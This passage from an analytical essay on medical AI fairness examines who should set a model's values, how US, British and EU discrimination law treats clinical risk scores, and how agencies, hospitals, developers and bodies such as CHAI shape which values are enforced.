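One proposal is for medical models to apply the same values for every user. A regulator could then test a model once, the public could read the rules, and a patient's advice would not depend on which hospital's app they used. This works well for honesty and for a ban on treating patients worse because of race or poverty, but badly where reasonable doctors disagree, because the developer's preference becomes the default for millions of people. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. The 12 models they tested were about as varied as the doctors, but a patient normally meets only one of them. Showing clinicians answers from several models would help but cost more, and someone would still have to choose the models and decide what to do when they disagree.

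The second proposal lets each health system set the values. Harvard DBMI's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that an audience member at a conference asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, and that he thought developers could and should tune models to local differences. Laws on involuntary treatment differ between places, and advice to get an MRI is of little use where the nearest scanner is a day away. A hospital board is also easier to hold to account than a distant software company. But health systems have budgets to protect and could present a preference for cheap care as a local value, and patients often cannot choose their hospital. Every local version would also need its own tests, since the triage study found that changing the prompt can make the same model fairer or less fair.

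Adjusting to the patient's values is the most attractive option for decisions that mainly affect the patient. Someone with advanced cancer may want every extra month or may want to be at home, and a model can ask which, as a good doctor does. But it may instead guess from the patient's religion, age or ethnicity, which would bring back the stereotyping that identity-swap tests are designed to detect. A patient's answers may also depend on how the model words its questions, as they do in surveys about sharing care. Patients also cannot set the values for decisions that affect others, since nobody should be able to move up a transplant list by telling the software that they value their own survival highly.

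The best arrangement is probably to divide the decisions. Developers and regulators would set minimum standards for everyone, including accurate facts and no unjustified differences between groups. Health systems would set and publish the rules for scarce resources, and patients would settle the trade-offs in their own treatment. The patients' role depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to be reliable. Until someone does, a model could present both options in a dilemma and ask the patient what matters to them before recommending either.

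## When unequal results are unlawful discrimination

A standard against unjustified differences between groups resembles existing discrimination law. But judges and civil rights agencies start with why an organisation treated people differently, whether a neutral practice harmed one group more, and whether the organisation had a good enough reason for it, rather than with a fairness metric. A model with unequal error rates can therefore be lawful, and a hospital may break the law by adjusting a model to equalise its error rates.

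### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. US lawyers also call it intentional discrimination, but it does not require hostility. If a hospital enrols Black patients in a programme at a lower risk score than White patients, it treats them differently because of race, even if it only wants to correct a bias in the score.

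Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule disadvantages one protected group more than others, whatever the rule's purpose. The US Supreme Court recognised it in employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance.

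A disparity is not enough to make a practice unlawful. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a law firm's briefing, describes how a case proceeded against an organisation that received federal money:

1. Data on outcomes showed that a practice affected one group more than others.
2. The organisation could defend itself by offering a substantial, legitimate justification.
3. It was liable only if an equally effective alternative would have had a less unequal effect, or if its justification was a pretext for intentional discrimination.

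Suppose a health service lends pulse oximeters to patients at home. The devices miss low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, which satisfies the first step. The service's aim of finding patients who are getting worse is legitimate. If no better device is available, the service is not liable, even though the results remain unequal.

The third step is harder to apply to the software that ranked patients by predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a model that predicts chronic illness instead is better at picking out sick patients but worse at picking out expensive ones. A court would have to decide what the programme is for before it could decide whether this model is an equally effective alternative.

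In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola classify proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact. It occurs when a model relies on variables correlated with a protected characteristic instead of the characteristic itself. They follow the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose standard example is redlining, in which US financial firms refused to serve mainly Black districts. This was useful to the firms because it let them exclude Black customers without mentioning race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not require intent, but the variable's usefulness must depend at least partly on its link with the protected group.

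An insurer's model might use postcodes because people who live far from a clinic need more expensive care. That would not be proxy discrimination, even if the postcodes were correlated with race. Using postcodes would be proxy discrimination if they improved the predictions mainly by revealing who was Black. An analyst with data on race could investigate by adding race to the model and checking whether the postcodes still improved the predictions.

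None of the fairness metrics measures any of these three things directly. The clinic's test described earlier flagged 24% of group 1 and 17% of group 2, a ratio of 0.71. Under a rule of thumb that US employment agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. But the test had the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, and it flagged a smaller share of group 2 because a smaller share of that group was ill. The ratio is a reason to ask the clinic for a justification, and the difference in illness rates would be a good one.

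Suppose two clinics use this test with the same threshold and get identical results. One chose the threshold to fit its budget, and the other chose it because a manager wanted fewer patients from group 2. Every fairness metric is the same for both, but only the second clinic has committed disparate treatment, and the evidence would be in its emails and minutes.

### Section 1557 and the rule on decision support tools

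Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every US hospital. It takes this list of characteristics and its means of enforcement from four older laws: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour and national origin), Title IX of a 1972 education law (sex), Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 (disability) and a 1975 law (age).

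In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a long rule on how to apply Section 1557. One short provision concerns "patient care decision support tools", which HHS defines broadly enough to include a formula on paper as well as AI. It is section 92.210 in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), and it has three parts:

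- A hospital or other covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make "reasonable efforts" to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using it.

The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The provision does not define "reasonable efforts", but in its commentary on the rule, HHS listed factors it might consider, including the organisation's size and resources, whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. One hospital might read the developer's documents and train its staff, while another tests every tool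 on its own patients each year. Both could argue that their efforts were reasonable, without knowing in advance whether HHS would agree.

The same rule shows that HHS can write a more precise requirement, one that an inspector can check. If a hospital uses machine translation for a text critical to a patient's rights or care, a qualified human translator must review the translation.

A hospital still has these duties when it buys software from another company. In the commentary, HHS wrote that covered organisations are responsible for their subcontractors and cannot "contract away their civil rights obligations" (Federal Register (2024)), though the passage was mainly about companies that run health plans for employers. A company outside the hospital is liable under Section 1557 only if it receives federal money from HHS or belongs to an organisation that does. Software developers usually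 meet neither condition, so the hospital is responsible for the model even though it may not be allowed to see how the model works.

### Why hospitals find the rule hard to follow

La Cava and colleagues think the rule may be impossible to satisfy. A patient whose disease the tool misses is denied care, while a false alarm leads to treatment with no benefit and some risk. Either error could count as discrimination if it is more common in one group. But when the disease itself is more common in one group, the groups' error rates and predictive values cannot all be equal.

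A developer could therefore fear a complaint no matter which of these it equalized. La Cava and colleagues cite the principle that "ought implies can" and ask HHS to specify which errors count as discrimination. Until it does, they advise choosing the metric that matches the tool's intended benefit. For example, if missed cases do the most harm, reducing them should come first, even if that means more false alarms in some groups.

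The disparate-impact test partly addresses this worry, because an organisation is not liable for a disparity that no equally effective alternative would reduce. However, a hospital would have to make that argument after a complaint, probably with a statistician's help.

The rule also covers discrimination based on combinations of characteristics, which is hard to test for because the groups can be small. La Cava and colleagues sorted 198,823 patient records from a Boston emergency department into 270 groups by race, sex, age and preferred language. They needed at least 175 patients in each group to detect even a difference as large as that between outcome rates of 20% and 50%. About 65% of the groups defined by all four characteristics were that large, and only 20% were large enough to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 50%. These records covered eight years of visits to a big urban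 hospital, so a small rural hospital could test hardly any combinations.

Perhaps the most serious complaint is that the duty to identify tools covers only those that use protected characteristics as inputs. La Cava and colleagues argue that this misses many of the best-known cases, including chest X-ray models and the cost-based software, which had no race input. They also expect hospitals to prefer tools without such inputs to avoid the monitoring, even when those tools work worse or produce less equitable results.

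La Cava and colleagues are right that the rule has a gap for X-ray models that use only the image. But the cost software used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. The duty to mitigate then covers "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", and that wording doesn't limit the duty to discrimination by age or sex. Since most clinical risk scores include age, the gap is probably smaller than La Cava and colleagues suggest. A separate question is whether an unintended racial disparity counts as "discrimination" in that phrase.

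HHS's Office for Civil Rights estimated that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour. La Cava and colleagues reply that experts took ten months to review a two-variable kidney equation. They propose a standard implementation guide, adapted for small hospitals, and perhaps a "safe harbor" that would protect any organisation that followed a set of steps. They would also prioritise audits of tools that affect outcomes with well-documented disparities, whether or not the tools use protected characteristics. HHS would still have to decide which disparities are well documented, though it could start from existing federal reports.

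### What a court struck down

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi annulled parts of the 2024 rule on 22 October 2025, holding that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice in June 2026 and confirmed that the others remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so hospitals still have to identify tools and mitigate the risks. HHS will not enforce the annulled provisions, so a transgender patient who believes that a tool discriminated on the basis of gender identity cannot rely on them.

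La Cava and colleagues expected the rest of the rule to last for some time, because HHS would have to publish a proposal and invite comments before repealing it, and the original took almost two years to write. That may be optimistic, since HHS changed its Title VI regulations in July 2026 without inviting comments. La Cava and colleagues also note that HHS can change how it interprets and enforces the 2024 rule without rewriting it.

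### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI prohibits discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. From December 1964, regulations under it also prohibited running those programmes in ways that had a discriminatory effect. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The Justice Department removed the prohibition on discriminatory effects from its regulations in December 2025, and HHS announced on 23 July 2026 that it was doing the same, with immediate effect.

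LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, lists three kinds of provision that HHS removed. The first was the effects test. The second required organisations that had discriminated in the past to take steps to overcome the results. The third allowed organisations to give special consideration to race, colour or national origin so that their services reached groups they were not serving adequately. This third kind matters a great deal to anyone considering race-specific thresholds to correct a model.

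HHS's first reason was its reading of the statute's text as a ban on intentional discrimination only. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same argument at greater length. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and in 2024 it ruled that a statute has a single best meaning, which agencies cannot go beyond. On this view, Congress authorized agencies to carry out the ban but not to extend it to conduct the statute permits.

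Sara Rosenbaum, a professor of health law, disputes this reading in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (2026). She points out that the statute uses the word "discrimination" but never "intentional". Officials wrote the effects test within months of the law's passage, which she treats as good evidence of what Congress meant. She is right about the words, but *Sandoval* is a serious obstacle to her reading. Still, the Court in that case assumed without deciding that the effects regulations were valid. The government had a respectable legal argument for removing them, but the Supreme Court had not required it to.

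The second reason was that liability for unequal results pushes organisations towards racial balancing, which means using race to equalise results. Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's civil rights office, said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The Justice Department added that an organisation cannot know its risk without analysing its results by race, and may then feel compelled to treat racial groups differently, which the Constitution usually forbids.

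A nervous hospital might well do this, but the old test did not require equal numbers, because an organisation could defend a disparity by giving a legitimate reason for its practice. A remedy also need not sort anyone by race. Having the cost-based software predict chronic illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest, without using race as an input. Someone had to compare the results by race to discover the problem, so the argument is stronger against measuring disparities than against this way of correcting them.

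Other critics are more concerned about proof. Representative Bobby Scott argues in *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions*, published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, that a policy's impact is often much easier to prove than an intention to discriminate. His example is AI that worsens existing disparities in Black maternal health under a policy that looks colourblind. The National Health Law Program says in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that the change also leaves people with limited English less protected. The objection about proof is strong for AI, because hardly any developer sets out to harm a racial group and a model has no intentions for a court to examine.

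HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. But an organization can know about a disparity without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The law would have been intentional discrimination only if lawmakers had chosen it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Under that test, a hospital that discovered a racial disparity in its software and kept using the software for convenience would probably not be found to have discriminated intentionally.

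### What remains of disparate impact under Section 1557

HHS changed its Title VI regulations but not Section 92.210, so it is unclear whether an unintended racial disparity can still violate Section 1557. Lawyers disagree, mainly about how much Section 1557 incorporates from the older laws. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination "on the ground prohibited under" each of them.

On one reading, Section 1557 borrows only the list of characteristics, and "discrimination" can mean something broader in health care than in Title VI. Rosenbaum calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. La Cava and colleagues, who wrote before the July change, expected most litigation over clinical algorithms to rely on disparate impact. LeadingAge also stresses that HHS's changes are limited to Title VI.

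On the other reading, each characteristic keeps the legal standard of the law it was taken from. Race comes from Title VI, so a patient alleging race discrimination would have to prove intent. Several federal courts have read Section 1557 this way. The 2024 rule also requires hospitals to comply with the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations. One of those was the effects test, but HHS has now deleted it, so the test probably no longer applies through that reference.

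For race, the second reading seems more likely to prevail, at least while the present administration decides which cases to pursue. Private lawsuits are unlikely to replace federal enforcement. Courts have allowed individuals to sue under Section 1557, but in *Sandoval* the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce the effects regulations under Title VI, and many judges would apply the same limit to effects claims under Section 1557.

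Patients with disabilities are in a better position. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's decision to pay for only 14 days of hospital care a year under Medicaid. About 27% of disabled patients who used hospital services needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of others. The Court reasoned that disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the same benefit, but it assumed that some unintended effects could violate Section 504. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed. The Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact at all, while the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim based on meaningful access to proceed in 2020. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Ninth Circuit case, but the parties withdrew it in 2021.

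A risk score that misses patients who are as ill as those it flags could therefore be open to legal challenge if the missed patients are deaf, but not if they are Black. For deaf patients, whether a challenge is possible might depend on the state they live in.

### Colorado's change of course

States can go further than federal law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) writes that a growing number of states have laws or regulations, enforceable by state agencies or private individuals, on disparate impact caused by AI. Colorado's 2024 law, the most ambitious, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. It covered health care, among other areas, but exempted some AI recommendations that needed a clinician to carry them out.

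Like Section 92.210, the law failed to specify how large a difference was too large. But it required deployers to assess each high-risk system for such risks, and it gave the state's attorney general the power to enforce that duty.

Colorado lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In 2026 they also replaced the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to disclose information about automated decisions, with exemptions for health care. Disclosure is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a patient received a notice. But a patient can learn little from a notice about whether the system ranks equally ill people differently, because detecting that requires comparing thousands of patients. The state's ordinary civil rights law still applies to hospitals, though it was not written with algorithms in mind.

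### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

In Europe, the counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination, and the law on it has not had a similar reversal. Under Great Britain's Equality Act 2010, a service provider discriminates indirectly if a "provision, criterion or practice" that it applies to everybody puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the provider cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The patient does not have to prove intent, but a court must consider other remedies before awarding damages for unintentional discrimination.

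In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to show why their group does worse. Older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew the reason. The ruling helps patients affected by a neural network, since often even its developer cannot say what causes a difference between groups.

Public bodies, including NHS hospitals, also have a duty to consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. An NHS hospital that bought a risk score and never tested it for bias could face the same criticism.

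The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and defines indirect discrimination in much the same way, requiring the means of achieving the aim to be "appropriate and necessary". A 2015 case about a Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, showed the directive's reach. The company had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at less than two metres elsewhere. It said the reason was tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company chose the district for reasons related to ethnicity, and otherwise could be indirect discrimination unless justified. The location of a meter is a simple example of what US scholars call a proxy.

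European protection has gaps too. The EU's main directive against discrimination based on age, disability and religion covers employment but not health care, so patients depend on national law. Many European hospitals also do not record ethnicity, so their patients may have a right not to suffer indirect racial discrimination but lack the data to prove that it occurred.

### Two scores under each regime

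Suppose a hospital selects patients for a programme using a score that predicts cost and does not use race as an input. Black patients have to be sicker than White patients to qualify. A second hospital uses the same score but sets a lower threshold for Black patients, so that patients who just qualify are equally ill regardless of race. The table shows the likely legal position under each regime, without considering other laws that may also apply.

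| | Cost score without race | Lower threshold for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI since July 2026 | Lawful unless the hospital intended the disparity | Probably unlawful |
| Section 1557 and its tool rule | Disputed | Probably unlawful |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Hospital had to use reasonable care to prevent unlawful differences | Possibly exempt |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Disclosure, unless exempt | Disclosure, unless exempt |
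| Great Britain | Unlawful unless proportionate | Unlawful unless it qualifies as positive action |
| EU race directive | Unlawful unless necessary | Unlawful unless national law allows positive action |

The cost score would be hardest to defend in Great Britain. The hospital could say that it wanted to direct scarce nurses to the patients who needed them, which is a legitimate aim. Avoiding expense alone is not enough under British case law. A judge would then ask whether the hospital could have achieved its aim in a less discriminatory way, and the hospital would have to explain why it predicted cost instead of illness. An EU court would ask much the same question, since a cost target is not "necessary" if another target works as well. In the US, even a patient who had the full study by Obermeyer and colleagues as evidence would probably have no federal claim based on race.

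Section 92.210 might still have some effect there. Because the score uses age and sex, the hospital has to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination. A careful hospital would also check the results by race, since it cannot be sure how a court or a later administration will read the rule.

US law treats the second score in nearly the opposite way. The hospital has tried to treat equally ill patients alike, and the score would do better on some fairness metrics, but it uses race to decide who gets a place. US courts allow this only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Few racial classifications pass this test. The hospital would struggle to show narrow tailoring, because changing the target would also have brought in more Black patients without using race. La Cava and colleagues suggest group-specific thresholds as one way to reduce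 disparate impact, but setting them by race now carries a serious legal risk.

HHS is also using Section 1557 against racial preferences. In September 2026 it found that admissions at Duke University's medical school violated Title VI and Section 1557 (HHS (2026)). Choosing students is different from choosing patients, but a hospital's lawyers would notice that the office that enforces Section 92.210 made the finding.

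Colorado's 2024 law was more favourable to the second hospital. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used solely to widen a pool of participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A lower threshold might have qualified for this exclusion, but the hospital would still have had to comply with federal law.

In Great Britain, the lower threshold would be direct discrimination against patients of other races, and a provider cannot justify direct discrimination simply by showing that it is proportionate. But the Equality Act allows positive action, meaning proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage or meet different needs connected with a protected characteristic. The EU directive lets member states allow similar measures. The hospital would still have to explain why it did not change the target first.

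Some race-specific thresholds have a better medical basis. The American Diabetes Association advises doctors to consider testing overweight adults for diabetes if they have another risk factor. It counts Asian Americans as overweight from a body mass index of 23 instead of 25 because they tend to develop the disease at lower weights. British guidance also uses lower thresholds for several ethnic groups, which a clinic there could defend as meeting a different need. A US clinic could argue that it offers everyone the test at the same level of risk, but it would still be using race to decide who gets tested. The kidney waiting-time credit, which is available only to Black candidates, is easier to defend because it reverses the effect of an equation that itself used race.

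## Who decides which values are enforced

The same risk threshold can be lawful under one set of rules and unlawful under another, so whether a value is enforced depends on who has the power to change what a system does or to penalise the people who run it. This power is different from the right to decide, which someone has when the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. A developer that sets a default threshold has power over patients in hundreds of hospitals, none of whom agreed to it. A patient with cancer has a strong right to decide about her own treatment, but no power over how a company trains the model used to advise her.

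### Legislatures and agencies

Legislatures decide which characteristics the law protects, who can sue and what public money pays for. The best argument for their authority is that voters can remove them. Whether to maximize total benefit or give priority to the worst off is a political decision, and expertise in statistics or medicine does not entitle anyone to make it for everyone else. The best objection is that a majority can neglect a minority, which is why many countries prevent an ordinary vote from overriding some rights. Legislators also tend to write laws in general terms and leave the difficult choices to others.

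Agencies make many of those choices. HHS decides what counts as "reasonable efforts" to prevent discrimination, and the FDA decides how much an oximeter's error may differ between skin tones. Agencies employ people who can read a validation study, and an agency usually has to publish a proposal and respond to comments before it makes a rule. But nobody elects agency staff, and a new president can reverse an agency's priorities without any change in the law. The removal of the Title VI effects test in 2026 is one example, and Medicare provides another.

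### Equity rules for Medicare Advantage

More than half of people with Medicare are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with federal money. In December 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed requiring these insurers to provide services equitably "irrespective of delivery method or origin, whether from human or automated systems".

CMS gave the example of software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that clinics can double-book them. Poorer patients miss more appointments because of transport, childcare and working hours, so they get more of the double-booked slots, wait longer and miss even more appointments. CMS suggested that insurers could comply by limiting the effect of biased input data, regularly reviewing their systems for discrimination, and avoiding discriminatory uses of outputs known to be biased, such as predictions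 of how much care someone will use. Such predictions closely resemble the cost score. Insurers would also have been responsible for software they licensed from other companies.

Several professional groups supported the proposal. FAH (2025), a letter from the Federation of American Hospitals, argues that AI tools need guardrails because their lack of transparency creates risks. ACPA, an association of physicians who advise hospitals on insurance matters, reported that its members were seeing more denials and delays, although insurers had promised faster approvals. AMIA (2025), which represents more than 5,500 health informatics professionals, also supported the aim, but asked how CMS would check that insurers complied and wanted third parties to validate the algorithms. The question about compliance was fair, because the proposal did not define equitable access or specify how large a difference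 between groups would violate it.

Healthcare Dive pointed out at the time that the incoming Trump administration would make the final decision. In April 2025, CMS announced that it would not finalise the AI guardrails or a proposal to expand insurers' analyses of health equity. It gave no reason in the announcement, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025). According to Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, CMS said it would keep considering whether AI needed new rules.

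Dropping the guardrails probably had little legal effect. CMS had said they clarified existing policy and would create no new burden, and the law already prohibited plans from limiting benefits because of someone's health. Opponents could reasonably call the guardrails unnecessary for that reason. Supporters could reply that insurers are more likely to check their software if a rule specifically mentions software.

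The next change removed existing duties. Each insurer has a committee that reviews its policies on which treatments need approval in advance. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) ended the requirements that these committees include a member with expertise in health equity and that they analyse the effects of their policies on equity each year and publish the results. The agency also dropped a planned reward for plans that served disadvantaged members well, and kept an older one for consistently high performance across all members. It described the equity duties as part of a set of duplicative and burdensome rules that had limited choice, hindered innovation and raised costs.

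Patil and Graham describe the purpose of the compulsory report as showing whether insurers deny care more often to some populations. Outsiders will find that much harder to discover without the report, although it does waste money if nobody acts on it. The analysis needed improvement because it combined all services. Suppose two groups each request 900 scans and 100 nursing-home stays. An insurer refuses 45 scans and 5 stays in the first group, and 30 scans and 20 stays in the second. It has refused 5% of each group's requests overall, but 5% of the first group's nursing-home stays and 20% of the second group's. One of the proposals that the agency abandoned in 2025 would have required separate figures for each service.

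### The order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

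The order covers what the government buys, so it applies to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private one. The concepts it counts as DEI include unconscious bias and systemic racism. WHO treats equity as a principle for good medical AI, but the order describes it as part of a threat to reliable AI.

The White House budget office then turned the principles into contract terms. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for

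- a policy on acceptable use,
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes known risks and test results,
- guidance for users,
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can also ask for bias test results, such as those from tests that use paired prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of a US state. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

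Most equity policies lack penalties like these, but neither document defines a test that a model could fail. Suppose a doctor at a veterans' hospital asks why Black women in the US die more often in childbirth. An answer that discusses racism in health care uses a concept on the order's list, but leaving out the research on racism may violate the truth-seeking principle. The budget office's shorter wording makes it easier to defend including that research. Some tests could serve both equity and neutrality. For example, changing only the patient's race in a triage case shows whether a model favours Black patients or disadvantages them.

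To justify the order, the White House cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developer had put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. It argues that government should hesitate to regulate private models but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice truth to an ideological agenda. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump's blunter claim that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A more persuasive version of the argument is that officials serve people of every political opinion, so a few software companies should not be able to influence their work through undisclosed political judgments.

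Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy at a non-profit, agrees in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the government should buy nonpartisan systems but doubts that the guidance will achieve this. She objects that vendors test their own products and receive the complaints about them, and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most large developers already had contracts. She also accuses the administration of selective enforcement, which is a serious charge when the rule's stated purpose is neutrality. The administration expanded its use of xAI's Grok after the model had produced conspiracy theories and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points.

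The order may also influence the models that private hospitals use, because the government buys so much that its terms could affect the whole industry (Route Fifty, 2025, *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. One complaint concerned the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some of the changes that industry had requested, and the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance to buyers that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

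An elected president has a fair claim to set terms for federal purchases, and the same claim supported the Medicare proposal under President Biden. So anyone who accepts one of these policies and rejects the other needs a reason other than who made it. But winning an election does not settle medical facts, and it is a weak basis for deciding which groups deserve protection from discrimination.

### Developers and hospitals

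Developers have the most direct power over a system. They choose its training data and target, and some publish rules for its behaviour, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. They know best what the system can do, and they can correct it for every customer at once. But patients cannot vote them out, and developers' interests differ from those of patients. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, warn that developers may put a model's performance ahead of fairness and interpret fairness differently from the people the model affects.

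One common proposal is to recruit a more diverse workforce. In 2021, only 3.2% of new US PhDs in AI went to Hispanic graduates and 2.4% to Black graduates. A more diverse team might well notice problems that others miss, but a Black engineer works for the company and was not chosen by Black patients to represent them. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk therefore also want developers to negotiate fairness criteria with the people affected, and to repeat the process as the system changes.

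Hospitals decide which systems to buy, where to set the threshold for flagging a patient, and what happens to flagged patients. They know their patients, have a legal duty to care for them, and can switch a system off. But they also have budgets to protect, and many lack the staff to examine what they buy.

*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) gives some idea of how hospitals use this power. The researchers interviewed 17 people responsible for data or AI at 13 US academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They asked about inequity last, to see whether anyone would raise it unprompted. Only a minority of interviewees said they considered inequity, racism or bias when governing predictive tools. People at nine centres mentioned concern about equity or bias, but only four centres made it a priority, often because one person there happened to care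 about it.

Most of those who discussed equity treated it as a property of the model, asking whether the training data were representative and whether the model worked equally well for different groups. A few also asked what would happen to patients. One interviewee described a model that predicted missed appointments, much like the example that CMS later used. The people likely to miss appointments included wheelchair users and patients without transport, whom double-booking would especially harm, so removing race and religion from the model's inputs would not have solved the problem.

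The sample is small, and hospitals may do more now because the interviews took place before HHS issued its rule on decision support tools. Academic centres also have more resources than most hospitals, yet one interviewee had only half of a statistician's time for this work. Another said that smaller hospitals "just take the vendor package". In those hospitals, the developer decides in practice which values are enforced, whatever formal authority the hospital has.

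### Professional bodies and the Coalition for Health AI

Professional bodies write the guidelines that doctors follow and that courts consult when a patient alleges negligence. When two kidney organisations recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that omits race, much of US medicine adopted it without any need for legislation. The argument for their authority is that they understand the clinical consequences of an error and their members have ethical duties to patients. But clinical knowledge does not resolve a conflict of values, and professionals may not share their patients' views. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk cite research in which patients preferred AI that ignored race and gender, while clinicians might consider those characteristics necessary for an accurate diagnosis.

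The Coalition for Health AI, known as CHAI, brings together hospitals and the companies that sell to them. It began in 2021, and its early participants included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. By 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations. In September of that year it published guidance with the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals. The guidance has seven parts:

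- policies and a governance structure for AI,
- privacy and transparency for patients,
- data security,
- continuing checks on quality,
- confidential reporting of safety problems,
- assessment of risk and bias,
- staff training.

Under the guidance, hospitals should find out how the developer tested the system for bias and whether the data represented patients like theirs. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a maximum gap between groups. Hospitals still have reason to take it seriously, because Joint Commission accreditation is one way to qualify for Medicare payments. If the Joint Commission ever made the guidance a condition of accreditation, a private agreement would have nearly the force of a regulation.

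Some federal politicians and officials object to that prospect. In 2024, Republican members of Congress worried that laboratories linked to CHAI would let large companies judge their smaller competitors' products. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, told Politico that CHAI did not speak for the department, and officials accused the coalition of behaving like a cartel. CHAI replied that its work is voluntary and that many of its members are start-ups.

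The concern about competition is reasonable, since a large company can afford paperwork that might put a small one out of business, and seats for start-ups do not guarantee them influence. But HHS has not offered hospitals a detailed alternative. Without a shared standard, a small hospital would have to rely on what the vendor tells it, which also favours well-known companies.

### Patients and the groups that speak for them

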